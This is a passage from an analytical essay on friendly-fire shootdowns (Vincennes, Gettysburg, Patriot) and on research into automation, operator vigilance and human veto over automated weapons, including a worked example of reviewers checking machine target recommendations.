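The ship and the airliner had no common ground either. *Vincennes* broadcast warnings to an "unidentified aircraft" with a certain course, speed and altitude. The pilot may never have heard them, and investigators admitted that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was trying to contact. The U.S. Naval Institute article cites a Navy report that found only one warning that could not have been mistaken for a message to another aircraft. *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the launch and included the aircraft's transponder code, which the pilot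 could have recognised.

The crew of *Sides* was also in the best position to notice the error. The ship was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and received much the same information over the data link. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat because it was climbing, slow and emitting no radar signals. The data link did not convey this judgement to Rogers, or Rogers's judgement to Carlson. When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to shoot, he assumed that a more advanced ship with an intelligence team must have information he lacked. Some of his own crew had recognised the airliner's code, but he learned this only after the launch. Carlson later accepted some responsibility for not asking Rogers to reconsider.

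### USS *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

Early on 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile of the kind Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the incident using the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

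The crew should have had several independent ways to recognise the jets. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that aircraft automatically send their position and identity over Link 16, the modern data link. The crew could also have used IFF or learned from the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. None of these gave the captain a correct picture that night.

Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks. Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening, although it came back at least two hours before the shootdown. The ship's IFF also failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes failing to match replies with tracks from the wider radar network. The ship kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

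The IFF fault was especially dangerous because the people on duty did not know about it. The value of a missing reply can be written as a ratio:

*strength of evidence = chance of no reply from a missile ÷ chance of no reply from a friendly jet*

Suppose friendly jets answer 95 of every 100 challenges and missiles never answer. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet (1 ÷ 0.05), so it is strong evidence of a missile. If the equipment has failed and displays no replies, silence is equally likely from both (1 ÷ 1) and is not evidence of either. An undisclosed fault can be worse than having no IFF, because the screen looks the same in both cases and the crew may still treat silence as strong evidence of a missile.

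**Training.** *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. One member of the group's staff told investigators that joint exercises had left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Investigators also criticised the operators' proficiency and found that key crew members had not followed procedures that would have prevented the shootdown.

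The cruiser *Gettysburg* ran the group's air defence but had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned, and observers on *Gettysburg* came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system labelled the two jets that *Gettysburg* fired at "unknown" rather than "friendly".

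The cruiser crew's false belief that every jet had landed probably contributed a great deal to the mistake. An unknown track is ambiguous while friendly aircraft are still flying, but it looks much more like a missile once the crew has ruled them out. The crew was mainly wrong about the object's identity. They and the pilots would have agreed that there was an object at that position, but only the pilots knew what it was.

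Even an explicit warning did not restore common ground quickly. After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The call did not identify a track, and there was confusion about what *Gettysburg* was shooting at. The group's staff had first noticed trouble when its military lawyer saw friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a missile.

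The investigation held the cruiser's captain responsible. It found that he "had low situational awareness", that his team had been unable to help him regain it, and that he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but omits the equipment problems.

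That omission makes the human causes seem to explain more of the shootdown than they did. Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. But a fault common to many ships is unlikely to fully explain such a rare event. If the operators had known about the fault, or the carrier had told them which jets were still in the air, they would have had good reason to hold fire.

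### Where each error could have been caught

On *Vincennes*, the combat system had the airliner's correct altitude and reply code, but the people making the decision had the wrong information. Rogers's air warfare adviser relied on what trusted colleagues said, although a glance at the adviser's own console would have shown that they had the altitude wrong. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large display, which did not show it, and making the IFF range setting follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that an officer should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the situation just before firing.

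The same remedy would have worked less well on *Gettysburg*, where an operator who checked the console would have seen the label "unknown" and might have become more confident in the mistake. The pilots and the carrier had the missing information, so the useful check was to ask them, but the crew had little reason to ask unless it knew its own equipment was faulty. Both crews had little time to sort this out, but *Sides* and the carrier group show that a second ship with better information helps only if somebody there speaks up and somebody else listens.

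Neither shootdown supports a simple claim that automation causes friendly fire or attacks on civilians. In March 2026 a crewed fighter reportedly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. If so, the pilot attacked the wrong aircraft without an autonomous weapon selecting the targets. Such mistakes are also old, and *Who Goes There*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, has a chapter on their historical causes. Investigators need more than a hit on a friendly aircraft to blame a loss of coordination with a machine. They need evidence of a specific mismatch, such as an IFF setting left on an airfield while the selected aircraft flew away from it.

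## Losing awareness while the machine does the work

A crew can know which mode its weapon is in, have the right aircraft in mind, and still fail to notice that the computer is about to make a mistake. People who watch a machine do a task usually follow it less closely than people who do the task themselves, and they find it harder to step in. This reduced ability to notice a failure and take over is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*, though it also affects operators who are on the loop. A Patriot operator in automatic mode may have 30 seconds to stop a launch, but that time is little use if the operator hasn't followed events well enough to know whether to stop it.

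### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Its central irony is that automating a process can make the human operator's contribution both more important and harder to provide.

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

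Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner. And because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

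Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge cited studies of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, to argue that people monitoring a display where very little happens can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour, even if they are highly motivated. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew relied on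 a system that should have warned them that the flaps were in the wrong position for takeoff. The system failed, nobody checked the flaps by hand, and only one person on board survived.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If the computer works faster and uses more data than a person can, the operator can't repeat the work in time. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because it relies on the same human judgement that the designers wanted to improve on.

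That is probably too strong for air defence, because a crew can have evidence the computer lacks, such as a radio message about returning jets, and can doubt a label without repeating the computer's work. But to do this the operator has to keep up with the radio and the tracks, which is difficult for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they fail so rarely that their operators get almost no practice.

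### Four causes with different remedies

The out-of-the-loop problem has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Vigilance falls over a long watch, so shorter watches should help.

*Passive processing* can affect someone who is wide awake and looking at the screen. People who choose an action themselves must first work out what is happening, which helps them understand and remember it, but people who watch a computer choose can skip that step.

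Automation also changes the feedback operators get. It can hide a developing problem by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a case in which an autopilot compensated for a failing engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The pilots learned of the trouble only when the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered.

Skill decays over months or years. Patriot crews have never steered missiles by hand, so the skill they are most at risk of losing is judging whether a track's label is right.

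### Which functions are costly to automate

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, studied these causes in an experiment published in 1995. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, until the system failed. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while the system was working strongly affected their awareness, and the researchers thought passive processing was the most likely reason.

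Endsley and David Kaber then compared ten levels of automation. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours, sizes and speeds move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers split the task into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the student, the computer or both.

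Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. They overlooked the most boxes, letting them reach the centre, when they worked entirely by hand.

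In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which apparently describes the same experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999) added results for when the automation failed. Automating implementation had helped most in normal conditions, but it made recovery from failures worse. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised awareness, although it improved performance only slightly.

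In this experiment, automating the carrying out of an action did more harm than automating the choice of action. This may be because students who had been eliminating boxes themselves were in practice when they had to work by hand. If so, the result has limited relevance to Patriot, whose crews never have to take over guiding a missile.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Other experiments gave conflicting results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe their earlier meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 of these experiments. The degree of automation (DOA) is higher when a computer does more of a function or takes on later functions, such as selecting an action. They use the term "lumberjack effect", based on the idea that taller trees fall harder, to mean that more automation improves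 performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails.

The meta-analysis, published in 2014, used a measure called Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two rankings. Leaving aside ties, it is:

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, which gives three pairs of levels. If performance after a failure is worse at the higher level in two pairs and better in one, τ is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. τ ranges from −1, if performance always falls as automation increases, to +1, if it always rises. The researchers calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the results.

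| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no clear change in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, no clear change in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no clear change in 4, higher in 2 |
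| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no clear change in 4, higher in 2 |

Automation's benefit in normal conditions is fairly consistent, but its drawbacks are less so. The average effect on awareness only just reached statistical significance, and awareness rose with automation in two experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's.

These values also don't measure how large the effects were. Because τ uses only rankings, it could be the same whether an operator takes one second longer to recover or a minute longer. The researchers treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, so a small experiment could miss a real effect and count as "no change". They chose this method because few of the original studies reported effect sizes.

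The researchers also separately examined six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that helps select an action. The trade-off was much steeper, with an average τ of +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a failure. They concluded that people should stay involved in selecting and carrying out actions if their ability to take over matters. A Patriot crew crosses the same boundary when it switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

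However, the −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's result that automating selection raised awareness. It is plausible that crews lose more when they no longer choose the action, but these experiments don't firmly establish it.

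### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators of nuclear plants and other complex systems, doubted that such results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

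The four experiments show little sign of the trade-off. As automation increased, normal performance improved in one, did not change in two and got worse in the fourth. Awareness did not decline in any of the three that measured it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

In 2019 Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment with professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulation. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers varied how much of the test it automated. With more automation, the crews' awareness improved and they handled failures no worse. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect had little to offer designers of complex systems.

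Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that a valve had failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. More help from a working assistant might well make a broken valve easier to handle, but the lumberjack effect is about failures of the assistant itself. They also objected that the awareness test had operators identify which readings were important rather than report their current values, and that the study had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance during a failure.

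With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. In their own ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems when the system did more, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not declined.

The reply weakens the nuclear study as evidence against the effect but adds no evidence that professionals suffer from it. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the shortage of such evidence was a drawback of their meta-analysis and that the question remained open. To settle it, researchers would need to make the automation itself fail without warning while professionals use it in a realistic simulator.

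The disagreement over what counts as a failure matters for Patriot. The nuclear operators had a working assistant and a problem elsewhere. A Patriot crew is in much the same position when the computer correctly identifies an incoming missile, but not when it labels a friendly jet as a missile, because then the assistant itself has failed. The nuclear results are therefore mildly encouraging about defence against real attacks but offer little reassurance about fratricide.

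### Long watches in a Patriot shelter

In 2004, after Patriots had destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane asked for help. He was the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school. Hawley recalls an email in which Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that nobody should expect people to stay highly vigilant through long uneventful periods. He interpreted the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to work out what was going on.

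Boredom probably explains less about the two shootdowns than Vane's phrase suggests. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules permitted. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director responded to a reported missile by ordering launchers to ready. Both crews had noticed the track and acted on it, but did not question how the computer had identified it. This fits another of Vane's worries, "absolute trust in automation", quoted in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006).

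After studying the shootdowns, Hawley and colleagues recommended giving operators a more meaningful role and reconsidering how much expertise the job required. The Army's board of inquiry had criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement, and thought Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". According to Hawley, the Army was very confident in the system after the 1991 Gulf War, and reduced the training and experience of its crews.

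A later study suggests that poor understanding remained a concern. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). Participants ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. The published rankings cover 26 of the participants. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by difficulty combining critical information to maintain awareness, at 5.6. Not knowing the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias, which here meant accepting the system's recommendations uncritically, averaged 3.0.

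Many soldiers ranked automation bias low because they thought the Army's warnings about it had worked. They may be right, but people who trust a system too much are unlikely to notice that they do. Warrant officers who specialised in the system seemed more worried about automation bias than others, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

Vigilance was not one of the eight problems, so the rankings don't show how seriously crews took it, but Drzymala and colleagues concluded that it was essential and hard to train at home. Crews typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time when deployed, but they seldom monitor the system for long periods before then. Many soldiers also learned how Patriot works mainly by teaching themselves on deployment, when they had the time and equipment. Crews may therefore face their first long watch, while still learning the system, in a place where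 they might have to fire.

### From ten-minute trials to combat

It isn't clear whether laboratory experiments exaggerate or understate the problem for such crews. Trained soldiers know their system far better than students who have just learned a task, and they work in teams whose members can correct each other. But Kaber and Endsley's students watched for only ten minutes at a time, too briefly for their vigilance to drop much, and their automation failed often enough that they could expect failures. A Patriot crew could watch for 12 hours a day through a whole deployment without seeing a serious error, and be much less prepared for one than the students were.

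The experiments also tested a different kind of failure from a mislabelled track on a Patriot system. When the students' automation cut out, they had to take over a task they knew. A Patriot crew first has to notice the error, because the computer keeps running with the wrong label and an alarm for detected faults would not sound. Unlike the students, the crew then has to decide whether to hold fire, when its members could be killed if the track is a real missile.

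For these reasons, nobody can convert a τ of −0.34 into an expected number of mistaken launches. The direction of the effect is more reasonable to rely on, partly because aviation accident and incident reports often cite the same causes, as Wickens and colleagues mention. Even so, a crew that understands the system well may lose much less awareness than another crew with the same equipment.

### Practice, hard cases and longer assignments

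Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A Patriot crew could do this by spending part of a watch in semi-automatic mode with manual identification.

The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested a related idea in the laboratory. Thirty people did a control task while also watching a gauge, with the automation running for between 0% and 100% of the time. This proportion strongly affected their workload but had little effect on their awareness or their performance of the main task. The result is some evidence against the idea that periods of manual work keep people aware. It provides little evidence on whether such periods preserve skills over months, which was Bainbridge's main reason for suggesting them.

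Keeping operators busy can also backfire. Bainbridge described a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer gave them extra work. A crew facing several missiles would not have time for this checking.

Training with hard cases is more promising for Patriot because it addresses operators' failure to question the system's label for a track. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with events they hadn't been briefed on. Since 2003 the Army has added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught operators how to query the system about a track's classification.

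But Hawley and colleagues estimated that a surprise scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same people, who start to recognise it. They also warned against treating the Iraq incidents as isolated faults to memorise, because the next failure will probably look different. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as expected. This suggests that crews had learned to handle familiar cases better than unfamiliar ones, although he gave no figures showing whether the training had reduced mistakes overall.

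After more than ten years of research following *Vincennes*, the US Navy similarly concluded that Aegis crews needed to train as teams to adapt to ambiguous situations. Yet 36 years after *Vincennes*, the crew of *Gettysburg* had apparently not had enough of this training.

Longer assignments would give crews more time to learn. Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for Patriot and for a similar civilian job in the mid-2000s:

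| Operator | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28–40 months |

The American times could include as little as four months of on-the-job training. More than half of the enlisted operators' 19-week course covered maintenance rather than air battles. Israeli operators also had to pass regular practical exams after they qualified, and came off alert duty if they failed.

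Hawley and colleagues cited an estimate that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had still not lengthened Patriot training substantially, and that operators moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. He and his colleagues proposed the Army's warrant officer pilots as a model for change. These pilots stay in flying jobs and build expertise while other officers move into staff and command posts.

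The comparison is a good argument for longer training, but it does not prove that longer training prevents fratricide, because Hawley and colleagues did not show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. They stressed that people improve through deliberate practice, with an expert who explains why a decision was right or wrong. Time spent watching a console is not the same as practice, and keeping soldiers in the same job for longer would achieve less if they spent the extra time on routine drills.

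Experience is also unlikely to remove the limits on vigilance. Shorter turns at the console would address those limits more directly, but an operator who has just sat down needs time to understand what is happening. By Bainbridge's figures, that could take 15 to 30 minutes, about as long as anyone can watch a quiet screen effectively. The next operator would have to start following events before the previous one left, so a battery would need more qualified people for each watch.

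## What people can understand once they are removed from the decision

An alert crew can follow every track on the screen and still have no good reason to believe or doubt the labels on them. If the crew keeps up with events, which is hard after hours of watching, they know what the weapon is doing. To decide whether to stop it, they also need to know something about why it picked a target or when it tends to be wrong.

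A person can understand what a system is doing, why it is doing it, or when it will fail without understanding the other two. Suppose a Patriot system is in automatic mode and its operator sees a track labelled hostile at the top of the queue. The operator understands *what the system is doing* if they realise it is about to launch. They understand *why* if they know the track lost points for flying low and outside a safe corridor. They understand *when it will fail* if they know an allied jet taking a short cut home with its transponder off would lose the same points.

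People can sometimes predict when something will fail without knowing how it works. A handler can learn that a sniffer dog becomes unreliable when it is hot and tired without understanding the dog's sense of smell. But the handler needs to have seen the dog make mistakes and found out afterwards that they were mistakes.

### Written rules and learned patterns

Patriot's identification software in 1987 scored each track using a list of signs and points that people had written. Working through the list would be tedious but take only arithmetic. An operator who doubted a label could in theory use it to see where the score came from, and a trainer could work out in advance which harmless aircraft would be labeled hostile.

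Nobody writes such a list for a *learned model*, like a program that recognises military vehicles in drone video. Developers give the program many thousands of labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, or weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model may have millions or billions of weights. Anyone with access can read them, but no single weight represents "has a gun turret". The operator typically sees only a result such as "tank, 94%".

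A model trained on pictures has no list of reasons to look up, which makes it harder to know why it gave an answer. Its failures are also harder to predict. Suppose most of the tanks in the training pictures were in deserts and most of the tractors were in green fields. The model may come to rely partly on the background. It would do well in tests with similar pictures, then label a tractor in a desert as a tank. Developers could discover this if they thought to test for it, but they could not find it by reading the code.

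In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two forms of opacity. A system is opaque *in practice* if people could understand it but lack the training or the time. It is opaque *in principle* if nobody, including its developers, can understand it. They argue that nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, while rule-based software is generally transparent. Developers may also retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

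The contrast is less sharp for operators. Patriot's rules were in the manual, but the soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed still ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as the problem most likely to harm a mission. "In principle" may also be too strong, since researchers can identify what some parts of a network respond to. Still, the Army could teach its crews Patriot's identification rules after the shootdowns of 2003, while an army with a learned model has no such rules to teach and has to rely mostly on the model's track record.

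### The argument that a veto adds little

Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons give a person the power to approve or stop each attack. The argument against relying on this power alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A supervisor with a veto helps only by catching errors that the machine misses.
2. To catch them, the supervisor needs either independent evidence about the target or insight into how the machine reached its result.
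3. People who no longer detect and identify targets lose both, unless somebody deliberately restores them.
4. A veto on its own therefore adds little.

The claim about catching errors is reasonable if "error" is defined broadly. As Wood and Rebera point out, a system may correctly identify enemy soldiers but miss a reason not to attack them. A supervisor who notices that the soldiers are trying to surrender has caught an error, even though the system identified them correctly. Supervisors also give armed forces somebody to hold responsible, but that protects the people under attack only if it makes the supervisor more careful.

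The case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983, shows the need for evidence or insight most clearly. A computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov decided not to report an attack to his superiors, and he was right, because there were no missiles. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons.

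Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and the computer didn't use this kind of strategic knowledge at all. The satellite warning system was new, and he distrusted it enough to have a rough idea of when it might fail. Ground radar, which provided independent evidence, had not detected anything. He did not know why the computer had raised the alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

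Petrov could tell a false alarm from a true one, but an officer with the same veto who saw only the alarm could not. This officer would have no radar to consult, would know nothing about American strategy, and would have heard only that the system passed its tests. The officer could obey the alarm, or refuse to believe it because nuclear war seemed unthinkable, but would do the same whether the alarm was true or false. An officer who always refused would also have been right in 1983, but would be useless in a real attack.

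Petrov is only one case, and he is famous because he was right. Nobody has counted the officers who doubted accurate warnings or believed false ones.

Petrov's case also complicates the claim that people lose their grounds for doubt when machines take over detection. Automation takes away the evidence people would have gathered by doing the work, but they can still use their other knowledge. Petrov had not detected anything himself, yet he could judge the alarm because the Soviet Union had a second type of sensor and because he had relevant knowledge unrelated to satellites.

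The understanding people still have once they are removed from the decision may be less independent than it looks. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that commanders can end up judging the effects of an attack through the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. If a model wrongly labels a lorry as a missile launcher and then labels the wreck "launcher destroyed", the second label seems to confirm the first but adds no evidence.

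People can have the same problem without any machine. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three sources were perhaps less independent than they seemed, since the snipers and gunners may have seen the same movement, and the intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but thinks a system that could flag contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome.

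The conclusion therefore holds for a supervisor in the imagined officer's position, but it is much weaker for one who has a separate sensor, relevant knowledge and time to use them.

### Testing and limits before launch

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a person in the loop can create a false sense of security, but doesn't conclude that militaries should avoid delegating tasks to machines. In Kahn's example, the Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots are safer out of the loop, though they still watch closely and remain responsible.

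On this view, people should contribute most of their understanding before the machine acts. Engineers identify the conditions in which it fails, commanders avoid using it in those conditions, and trainers teach crews what to expect. It is then a mistake to focus on the veto, because the supervisor who can use it at the last moment is only one of several people who can prevent an error, and often has the least time.

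This objection is strong where conditions repeat. A catapult launch is much the same every time, and no one is trying to deceive the flight computer. But enemies try to deceive targeting systems and change their methods once they learn what works. Wood and Rebera also point out that opacity can undermine the limits themselves, since users can't keep a model out of situations where it fails if they don't know what those situations are. Those situations may also change each time the model is retrained.

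Some limits work even if the commander does not know how the weapon might fail. A commander who confines a weapon to a stretch of sea without civilian ships does not need to know how it might mistake a ferry for a warship. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as high altitudes, the open ocean and structured airspace. Airspace is the most doubtful of these, because Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft and *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Strict limits also have a military drawback, because an enemy can move to wherever the weapon may not fire.

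### Checking a target instead of finding it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person might need weeks to search a thousand hours of drone video for armed men, but only a few seconds to look at one clip that a model has picked out. This is a reason to doubt Bainbridge's view that a person cannot monitor decisions that a computer makes faster and with more data.

Wood and Rebera describe a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer sees on the video that the person is unarmed and takes no further action. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the model made the mistake. The video provides independent evidence, even though the model analysed it too, because the reviewer interprets it separately.

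Human review works when the reviewer's evidence can expose the machine's error. Video may show whether someone is holding a rifle, but it rarely shows whether that person belongs to an armed group, and a picture of a ship doesn't show what is in its containers. For such questions, the reviewer has to rely on other records. If the machine used the same records and they contain the mistake, even a careful check may only repeat it.

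People who only check a machine's recommendations also can't catch the targets it missed or the warnings it failed to give. In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues distinguish *errors of commission*, in which a person follows a wrong output, from *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A reviewer who looks only at flagged clips will never find an armed man the model overlooked. To catch such errors, someone would have to search at least a sample of the unflagged video, which is the slow work the model was supposed to replace.

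### Explanations from the machine

Developers of *explainable AI* try to give users some insight into a learned model. They may highlight the part of a picture that most affected the result, or have the system list its reasons in words. If this worked, a supervisor without a second sensor could catch errors by finding faults in the explanation.

The evidence that explanations help people understand a system's decisions is not encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review of automation bias and explainable AI by Romeo and Conti. In that review, the most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of mental effort to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

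This is plausible, because an explanation gives users something to check but also makes the output look more carefully considered. Users who can't check the reasons get only the impression that they are good. Suppose the console on *Gettysburg* had displayed "possible missile: no IFF reply". An operator who knew the ship's IFF was faulty would have had a reason to doubt the warning, but one who didn't know would probably have trusted it more.

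Even an accurate explanation can leave the reviewer wrong about the target. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to Keating, the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system, although questions remain about the role of the Pentagon's Maven software. An explanation that the system's records listed the building as a military site would have been accurate, but it would have helped only if it included the date of the record and the reviewer had a newer source to compare.

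Explanations are most useful when they direct people to evidence they can check. Human-machine teaming extends this idea with displays that show a machine's plans and uncertainty while it works.

### Reviewing 200 recommendations

An invented example shows how much depends on the share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a machine recommends 200 targets, of which 190 are sound and 10 are wrong. A reviewer approves or rejects each one, and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. The number of wrong targets that get through is:

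*wrong targets approved = wrong recommendations × (1 − share of errors caught)*

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.0% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 3 | 7 | 9.5 | 3.7% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 8 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.1% |

(The halves are averages over many such batches.)

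The reviewer who rejects targets at random is in the same position as the officer who sees only the alarm. They overrule the machine about ten times, which might look like active supervision, but the targets they approve are no more likely to be correct than before the review. How often people overrule a machine is therefore not evidence that they are catching its errors.

The reviewer who catches 30% of the machine's 10 wrong recommendations prevents three wrongful attacks, which seems a substantial benefit if each attack could kill a family. But the benefit depends on everything else staying the same. If commanders trust the review and accept a less accurate machine that makes 15 wrong recommendations, 10.5 will get through on average, slightly more than the 10 from the better machine with no reviewer. The false sense of security that Kahn describes could do harm in this way.

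A more accurate machine can also make its reviewer worse at catching errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut the machine's errors from ten to five, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches 30% of them instead of 80%. The number of wrong targets approved would rise from 2 to 3.5. These percentages are invented, and the drop may well be too steep, but a military that improves its machine also has to measure the reviewer again.

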